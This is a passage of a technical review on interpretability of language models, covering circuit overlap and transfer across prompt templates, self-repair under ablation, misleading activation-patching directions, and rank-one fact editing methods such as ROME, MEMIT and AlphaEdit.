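Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model with very few nonzero weights has to use the same circuit for every template. They used transformers that other researchers had trained on computer code with nearly all weights forced to zero, which makes the circuits for a task smaller. On a task about closing a string with the right quotation mark, the average overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 as the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, but ordinary dense models scored about 0.37. On a second coding task, the sparsest model had a higher overlap (0.45) than the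 dense ones (0.39 and 0.42). But overlap between the two different tasks also increased with sparsity, so a very sparse model may just be reusing the same few parts for everything. These results don't suggest that sparsity merged the templates' circuits.

### Why low overlap is weak evidence

Wu and colleagues' argument relies mostly on overlap between circuits, but a circuit search can return different connections even when the underlying computation is the same.

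Suppose a signal can reach the output through connection p or connection q, and either is enough. ACDC, a common search method, tests connections one at a time and removes each one if doing so barely changes the output. If it tests p first, it removes p, because q still carries the signal. It then has to keep q, the only route left. If removing p changes the output just enough to matter on a slightly different set of prompts, the search keeps p and later removes q. One circuit includes q and the other includes p, but each would work on the other's prompts.

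*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subgraphs for indirect object identification that both solve the task perfectly but overlap by only 4.1%. They may well be separate routes inside the model, but their low overlap does not mean that the model uses one route for some prompts and the other for the rest.

Sampling noise also lowers the overlap between circuits. When Méloux and colleagues redrew the discovery set, the circuits they found varied, more so in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small. Changing the method's settings also changed the circuits. For a year-comparison task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit with an overlap of 0.09 with the most typical circuit.

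Some of this instability comes from circuits that don't work in the first place. For indirect object identification in the same Llama model, the circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. When a circuit has only three connections, swapping one also changes the overlap a lot. These results are a good reason to distrust a single extracted circuit, but they are weaker evidence that the model itself is inconsistent.

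Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically. But in its 2026 version, Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing prompts changed circuits less than redrawing the prompts did. Circuits found on paraphrases disagreed with the full model on 15% of prompts, compared with 44% for circuits found on redrawn prompts. The two groups' results don't directly conflict, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task, where Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between the circuits for the two groups of templates.

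The circuit found can depend more on the search method than on the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two methods on six tasks. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks averaged 0.56.

Overlap also does little to predict transfer. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was lower, at 0.45, for the seven pairs that did not transfer at all, but knowing that two circuits have an overlap of 0.5 would still reveal very little about whether either would work in the other's place.

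### Circuits that differ but do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this problem using a copying task in the Pythia models, a family of language models with public training data. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. They took all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a control set that matched natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

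In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, changing the band added very little to the variation in connections already seen between repeated runs. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, while circuits from repeated runs on the same band had an overlap of 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the circuits are specialized.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in every condition and added those that appeared in only one. Specialized connections should have helped mainly on their own band. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. The share was 81% in the smallest model and between 93% and 96% in the other three. About nine in ten of these supposedly band-specific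 connections appeared in only one of the three runs.

The shared core that recovered at least 99% of circuit performance consists of connections found in at least three of the five conditions. The connections found in all five recovered only 14% in the largest model. We would expect this if the model has many equivalent routes and the search picks among them somewhat arbitrarily, because keeping only the connections found every time would then discard too many of them.

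The researchers then replaced the model's internal state at the final position of one prompt with the state from a prompt in a different band, and checked whether the model produced the second prompt's target. In all but the smallest model, this worked at least 94% of the time, and the results were almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. This is weak evidence about how the model found the answer, because in most of the models the swap worked best near the last layer, where the state may already contain the answer.

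### A control with two real routes

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a difference had there been one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task that requires two different computations. The first token of each prompt is a cue that determines which computation is needed. Under one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy whatever followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorized during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

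Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked whether the two rules used different parts of the network. If they did, ablating the attention heads in the last three of the four layers should damage copying and leave the memorized answers intact, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers should do the opposite. Six models passed, and the researchers ran the same search and transfer tests on them.

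| Measure | Circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy on the other circuit's prompts | About 1.00 | 0.577 |

Circuits of these sizes would overlap by 0.141 by chance. The test is a choice between the right answer and the answer the other rule would give, so an accuracy of 0.577 is not far above guessing. Connections specific to one rule did not help on the other, with a carryover of −6%, compared with the 81–97% for frequency bands.

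So the method can detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct. The control is an easy case because one rule depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. The differences in how a model processes two templates might be much subtler. The main experiment could detect accuracy differences as small as roughly one to three percentage points, but it did not look for specialization at particular word positions or within a single component.

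The control also shows why cross-testing is a better measure than overlap. Overlap was low both for the two rules and for the frequency bands of the largest Pythia model. Only cross-testing showed that the connections were interchangeable in one case but not in the other.

A circuit can fail a transfer test because the search missed a few necessary connections, even if the model computes the answer the same way on both versions. A circuit can also pass because it combines two mechanisms, as the mixed discovery sets showed. These tests keep the circuit and ablate everything else, whereas someone who wants to remove a behavior ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. If a model has two routes to the same answer, a circuit containing either one could pass the transfer test perfectly, yet ablating it might leave the behavior largely unchanged. Testing whether such an intervention transfers therefore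 requires ablating the components found on one version and measuring the behavior on another.

### Which changes matter

The results on transfer conflict less than they seem to. Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion task, the only one on which every circuit transferred, is much like the copying task in the Pythia study. Both groups therefore found that copying circuits transfer. For one model, the Pythia researchers also removed the ten unrelated words from the prompts, which changed the prompts' length and layout. Circuits found on one kind of prompt kept about 97% of their accuracy on the other.

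Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on subject-verb agreement, using a fixed type of sentence and nouns from different frequency bands. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit of band-specific connections carried over. On the same task, Wu and colleagues varied the sentence structure and found circuits with almost nothing in common. These results suggest that a circuit usually still works when only the words change, but may not when the sentence structure changes. The evidence about sentence structure is weaker because it consists mainly of circuit overlap and one experiment that swapped circuits.

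Some of the disagreement is about what counts as transfer. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words had an accuracy of 92.1% on common words, but circuits found on common words had only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. That seems plausible, especially since agreement circuits showed neither the size difference nor the same pattern of transfer. But under Rai and colleagues' rule, a gap this large would probably count as transfer in one direction only. Size can't explain the one-way results that Rai and colleagues found themselves, since they gave every circuit in a model the same share of connections.

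The search method may explain a little of the poor transfer. Rai and colleagues ranked connections with Hanna and colleagues' gradient-based method. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used that method to build circuits as small as those from ACDC, their accuracy was only 2% to 15% in the four larger Pythia models. If a ranking leaves out necessary connections, some transfers could look worse than they are. But this can't easily explain why a circuit scores 0.93 on its own version of the task and 0.27 on another, because that circuit clearly contains what is necessary for the first version.

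### Shared heads and different phrasings

Two prompts for the same task can differ by much more than their sentence frame. One might ask for the capital of Japan in words, while another lists "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" and leaves the model to infer the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these two styles on 17 simple tasks, with most results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers looked for attention heads whose output, when translated directly into words, describes the task. For antonyms, such a head produces words like "opposite" and "reverse". For capitals, one head produces "cities" with either style of prompt.

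On average, the two styles shared 73% of these heads. The criterion for including a head was loose, since only one of its top ten words had to match, on as few as a tenth of the prompts. A patching experiment gives better evidence that the heads have the same function in both styles. The researchers averaged the heads' activations over prompts of one style and copied them into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which don't specify a task. Activations from instructions and from examples improved the answers by similar amounts, but activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The patch recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

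These components transfer across very different prompts, but not every kind of task representation does. Yang and colleagues note that Davidson and colleagues had found mostly different heads for the two styles when they looked at function vectors, which are activations that trigger a task without necessarily describing it in words. Whether the two styles share heads therefore depends partly on which heads researchers look for.

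Prompts that share heads also don't always produce the same behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving antonyms for the same set of words varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. Prompts that led to right answers activated the shared heads more strongly on average, and artificially increasing the heads' activation corrected some of the wrong answers. An intervention could therefore target the right heads but need a different strength when the prompt is phrased differently.

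Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text, which are commonly used to evaluate other models. Circuits found before and after paraphrasing the instructions overlapped about as much as circuits found on two halves of the same data, so paraphrasing added little beyond sampling noise. Renaming the labels that mark the parts of the prompt changed the circuits noticeably more, even though it looks like a smaller edit to a human reader.

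Changing the form of the answer had an even larger effect. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues compared the same model's circuits for rating grammar and for answering yes-or-no questions about it. Of the 17 attention heads they analyzed, 3 belonged to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the yes-or-no circuit. They concluded that a shared part of the network forms the judgment and separate later parts turn it into the requested kind of answer. If so, changing a component found on rating prompts should affect both formats when it belongs to the shared part, but might affect only ratings when it is a rating head.

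### Large components and single neurons

Studies of transfer also disagree because they build circuits from components of different sizes. Li and Subramani compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They selected the highest-scoring 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

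They measured two properties. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap compares ablations: it is the drop in accuracy on a task after ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop after ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. These are the figures for the gradient-based method that Rai and colleagues also used:

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
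|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across prompts | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 29.4 |

The large components recur on nearly every prompt, but ablating the addition circuit, for example, damages other tasks about as much as ablating those tasks' own circuits does. The neurons are far more task-specific, but very few recur across prompts. A second search method gave somewhat different figures but the same contrast, with specificity gaps of 5.4 points for the large components and 26.8 points for the neurons.

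Much of the high reuse comes from MLP blocks that seem necessary for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits of all six tasks were MLP blocks. Finding the same MLP block in the circuits for two templates is therefore weak evidence that the model processes both templates in the same way, because the block would probably be in the circuit for an unrelated task too.

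This is also a concern for the judging circuits, whose shared part consists mostly of MLP blocks. Feldhus and colleagues therefore compared ablating the shared part with ablating random sets of components of the same size. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the shared part lowered accuracy on physics questions from 53% to 38%, while the random ablations lowered it to 23% on average. The shared part thus matters less for physics than randomly chosen components, but removing it still considerably harms an ability that has little to do with grading.

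The general pattern has exceptions. When Li and Subramani ablated only the large components that were in addition's circuit and not in another task's, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification, however, did not change the model's accuracy on that task. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features, the learned directions that Munigety used on GPT-2 small, did not avoid the tradeoff either. They were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

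The neuron results are more encouraging for localized interventions than the 3.9% figure suggests. Ablating the few neurons that did recur damaged the intended task far more than ablating other tasks' neurons did, and this held on prompts that Li and Subramani had not used to find them. However, those prompts were new examples of the same tasks, so the result does not show that the same neurons would matter in a new template.

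## Backup components and dormant pathways that mislead ablation and patching

Ablation and patching can identify the wrong components even on the discovery set. When other components compensate for an ablated one, it can look minor even if it is important. Patching can also put the network into a state that no prompt produces, which can make an unused component look important. Either error can lead researchers to edit the wrong component later.

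### Heads that fill in for missing heads

Ablation can greatly underestimate a component's importance, as the name movers in GPT-2 small show. These three heads copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating them changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup name movers compensate. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing only the name movers would therefore barely weaken the behavior, even though they seemed like a fairly safe target for an intervention.

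McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the change propagate through all later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, when it should have been at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information they might need.

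Two processes explain the gap. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. The other process involves late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the top answer. When ablation weakens the boost to that answer, these blocks lower its score less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two processes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

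Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But Chinchilla shows similar backup behavior and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the phenomenon a formula:

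self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Δlogit is the change in the right answer's logit after an ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. Ablating the head removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families, and found it for many heads in later layers. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied widely between tokens. For the same head, some tokens showed almost no repair, while on others the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

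Part of the repair happens because the model divides the final vector by a factor proportional to its length before computing the logits. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If the right answer has a logit of 10 and the factor shrinks by 2%, the logit rises by about 0.2, which is large compared with a direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair, but they warn against treating the figure as precise.

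Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. In the paper's example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. The early component's direct effect is x, but ablating it also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The remaining 0.7x counts as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the ablated component's function.

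These neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with the most repair and listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of those tokens. An ablation score is the head's contribution minus the repair on the prompts tested, so the score can change on new inputs. The head in the first example would score 0.2 on one template and 0.5 on another where nothing compensates, even if it contributed the same amount on both. Rushing and Nanda sampled general text and did not compare templates of a single task, so we don't yet know how often this happens between paraphrases.

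They are not very worried that self-repair will interfere with finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head usually still looks important after losing part of its score, and the mistakes are mainly in borderline cases. That is reasonable if the aim is to list a circuit's parts. Self-repair is a bigger concern if the aim is to remove a behavior, because whatever compensates is still in the network afterwards. They also note that on general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names when nothing has been ablated. So a head that seems to be only a backup on the discovery set may be a main contributor on other inputs.

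### Repair as a standing counterweight

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. They say that some later components already counteract a component before it is ablated, and that the ablation only removes what they were counteracting.

They tested this in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using prompts that ask whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) carry a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. Every true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. This gives a core neuron two natural values, and the researchers could set it anywhere on the line through them. They call the position on this line the dose:

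λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where v is the value they set, m is the midpoint of the two natural values, and Δ is the partner's value minus the original's. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes its information about true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

On this scale, the data determine the dose of an ordinary ablation, so the experimenter doesn't control it. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the model toward "False" harder than the false statement does. If the two values are 3 and 2, the same zero ablation gives a dose of −5. Mean and resample ablation have the same problem. An ablation could therefore have quite different effects on two templates even if the network processes both in the same way.

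Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component r contributed to the right verdict at several doses. A component that switches on in an emergency should contribute a constant amount until the core's signal is nearly gone and then jump. What they found was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is a baseline that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. If own is 0 and γ is −0.7, the component contributes −0.7 in the intact model, 0 once the core is neutral, and +0.7 when the core has the partner's value. Someone who saw only the first and last numbers would think the component was a backup that had activated to compensate for the change in the core. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights, with a negative slope, and 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also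 predicted the results at the half doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

This account fits the late MLP blocks in Chinchilla and the canceling neurons in Pythia well, but it is much less certain that it covers all self-repair. The main experiments use one task and one answer position, and the researchers chose candidates whose output vocabulary relates to truth or falsity. The line holds only for doses between −1 and 1. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to rescaling, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two groups measured different effects on different text.

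Both accounts imply the same practical shortfall for someone trying to remove a behavior, but they differ in what researchers can predict from them. If counterweights are a fixed feature of the network, their strength should be visible in its weights. Ahmad and colleagues did find that the alignment between the core's output weights and a component's input weights ranks the slopes reasonably well (correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Researchers might therefore be able to identify likely compensators before running any prompts.

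### A patch that creates its own effect

Compensation hides components that matter. The opposite error resembles S2 hacking, in that the experiment itself helps to produce the result. It arises mostly when researchers patch along a direction in activation space and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

patched activation = act(B) + (p(A) − p(B)) v,

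where p is the amount of each activation that lies along v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a network of three hidden units. The network takes a number x and sets the units to (x, 0, x). It then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and outputs the sum, which is always x. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because changing it would affect the output but it is 0 on every input. Only the third unit transmits x to the output. The table shows what happens when the network runs on 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run on 5.

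| What the patch copies | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| An equal mix of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as the correct one. The two runs differ by 4 in unit 1, but the patched direction includes both units 1 and 2, so the patch splits that difference and adds 2 to each. This gives unit 2 a value that no input could produce, which changes the output. The network would still output x if both units were deleted, even though the patch's effect on the output suggests that they carry the number.

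Such a patch can fail on new inputs. Suppose that on a new template, unit 1 tracks sentence length instead of x. The network's output doesn't depend on unit 1, so the network still works, and so does patching unit 3. But patching along the mixed direction now transfers differences in length, so it has no effect between two sentences of equal length.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it makes the model answer as though a feature of the prompt had changed, in this case which of the two names comes first. Patching along a direction in layer 8's MLP block reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, even though patching the entire block increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction dropped to 13.5%. They found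 a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't depend on anything the block has learned.

DAS also found a direction that passed these tests. It lies in the residual stream after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads that write the position signal and the name movers that read it. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the name movers can't read.

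The misleading direction still worked on new prompts. Makelov and colleagues evaluated all of these directions on names, objects, places and templates that they had not used in training. A patch that works through the wrong path can therefore also work on new inputs, as long as the disconnected part keeps varying with the feature.

### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, object to the test itself in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply it to unit 3, which actually carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the second part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching along the full direction moves it to 5. Only 20% of the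 effect is left, so the correct explanation would count as an illusion too.

They also think the GPT-2 result is weak. The MLP direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7% but flipped only 4.2% of the answers, whereas the residual-stream direction flipped 74.8%. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing the model's behavior. For example, it halves if the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. They take the 4.2% to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that consistently supplies half of it matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

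In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues expect that such directions would not generalize to any other facts. This is ordinary overfitting, which a larger discovery set would reduce. But adding prompts from the same template would not help when a disconnected unit tracks the feature on every prompt in that template.

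The reply shows that losing most of an effect after removing the ignored part doesn't prove that the effect is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the three-unit network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the axes of its hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the faithful one. But the reply doesn't account for the comparison with the whole MLP block. If copying everything the block computes slightly strengthens the original answer, the block is not what changes the answer when the names are swapped.

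### Learned directions that outdo the whole state

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. Part of a state can therefore have a larger effect than all of it only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

In their two-dimensional example, switching prompts changes the state by Δ = (1, 0), and the output responds to both coordinates equally, w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state moves the output by 1. Patching along a direction d of length 1 moves it by

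e(d) = (d · w)(d · Δ).

Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one changes it by −0.207. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, so that w = (0, 1), copying the whole state doesn't change the output, but patching along the halfway direction still changes it by 0.5. This second case has the same form as the dormant pathway.

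DAS normally trains with a loss that keeps rewarding a stronger push toward the target answer, so it should pick directions with an inflated effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in models from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state is equivalent to switching the entire prompt. DAS exceeded the effect of that switch in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could exceed it. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3 times that of the switch, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to target the effect of the switch, the learned direction's effect was typically within about 3% of the switch's.

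In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the prompt.

The excess sometimes carries over to new prompts. In the two-name version of indirect object identification, it persisted on held-out templates in all 13 cases. In other tasks, it often disappeared when the test prompts used a different construction or template from the training prompts. So a good result on held-out names is not enough to distinguish what the network does from what the training added. A large effect also doesn't by itself mean that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also had a larger effect than the whole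 state (140.7% versus 123.6%).

### How often networks have hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which patches work for the wrong reason. To make this testable, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four language models. These pathways stay inactive on every benchmark prompt but can change the answer when a patch pushes the model into an unusual state. Switching them off reveals which patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways took the form of unusual activity in individual units, 81–100% of the successful patches found by distributed alignment search (DAS) got most of their effect from those pathways.

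That result shows only what the search does when such pathways are available, since the researchers had built theirs to be reachable. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches showed a similar dependence on unusual activity. But when Liu and Chen tested subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B and barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the signal, about 30% of its remaining successes looked suspect. Their method can also miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal, so the low figures don't prove that such pathways are rare.

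### Checks before relying on a localization

The most useful check for compensation is to score every component again after removing the ones already found. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, whatever score researchers compute for each component there. They therefore rank each component u by

growth = effect of ablating u with the found set removed − effect of ablating u with the found set in place.

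In GPT-2 small, the growth score ranked a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score computed on the intact model did so 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Removing other sets of three heads did not expose the backups, although it did comparable damage. The growth score still depends on the prompts, so it has to be measured again on new templates, and it can be used to find backups only for components that are already known.

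Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation, which changes the length of the final vector more than other replacement values do, and suggest holding the normalization factor fixed. The dose experiments imply that a single deletion is not enough evidence. If the two natural values of a component are known, setting it to several points between them shows whether later parts respond gradually or switch on abruptly.

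Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who patches a learned direction also copy the whole state at the same site and report both effects. They also copy the site together with one other part of the prompt at the same layer, in case the site has an effect only in combination. If copying the whole state has no effect but copying the direction does, the direction's effect is not evidence that the network uses that site. The comparison takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts. It would not detect the mixed direction in the three-unit network, because copying all three units also gives exactly 5.

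In cases like that, researchers need to examine what happens after the patch. In Liu and Chen's tests, the distance from the patched state to the nearest normal state was a poor guide to whether the patch worked through a hidden pathway, and often indicated the opposite of the truth. A better test was to force later neurons back into the ranges they have on ordinary prompts with the same answer and measure how much of the patch's effect survived. This separated genuine successes from planted ones well when individual neurons left their normal range, but unreliably when they didn't.

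All of these checks test whether a patch or an ablation reveals the route the network normally uses to reach an answer. The same problem is more serious for an edit trained to remove a behavior. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that such an edit might suppress the behavior through a route the network doesn't normally use and leave the original route in place, though they did not test any edits of this kind.

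## Editing facts at the place where causal tracing finds them

Unlike patching or ablation, fact editing permanently changes the weights of the component that an experiment identified. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), together with causal tracing. ROME can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by changing one matrix. It is harder to determine how the edited model will answer other questions about the tower.

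### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing determines where ROME makes its change. It is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the right answer is "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model will probably get the answer wrong. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts back the state from the clean run at one token and one layer.

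The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. On a similar prompt, Hase, Bansal and colleagues measured a probability of 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023). If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.4.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers detect the subject and add stored information about it, and that attention heads in later layers carry this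 information to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new fact into a matrix

An MLP block has two weight matrices. The first helps turn a token's state into neuron activations, and the second, W, turns those activations into the block's output. ROME treats W as a store of keys and values. The neuron activations are the key k, and the output Wk is the value stored under it.

To insert a fact, ROME first computes a key k* for the subject, averaged over short texts that end with the subject's name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model give the new answer when the block outputs it. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". The new matrix is

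Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

C records which directions keys usually take, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, it follows from the formula that the block's output changes by v* − Wk* times

s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

A prompt whose key gives s = 0.3 therefore gets only 30% of the change. GPT models process text from left to right, so the key at the end of "The Eiffel Tower" depends only on the text up to that point. Rewording what comes after the name doesn't alter the key, so an edit should still work after that kind of paraphrase. But an unrelated question that begins with "The Eiffel Tower" gets the same change, which is why ROME needs the penalty.

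MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands of facts at once. Its change to each matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where K₁ contains the new keys, R is the difference between the desired values and the current outputs, and C₀ is a weighted version of C. ROME forces the matrix to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes the squared error over old and new facts together, a difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) spells out. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers that causal tracing picks out. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8.

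AlphaEdit, a more recent editor by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to protect everything else the model knows. It takes the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and restricts the edit to directions that those keys barely use. If P is the projection onto these directions, then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the block's output for the protected keys stays the same. (In practice this is approximate, because real keys use almost every direction a little.) After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer to the old one on 98.9% of the edited prompts and 94.2% of paraphrases, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. On similar subjects that nobody had edited, however, it preferred the true answer only 67.9% of the time, down from 89.5% before editing. The guarantee evidently doesn't cover everything that an editor would want to leave alone.

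### Where information passes and where a change takes hold

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in the layers where that fact has the largest tracing effect. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used ROME at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible improvement each edit achieved:

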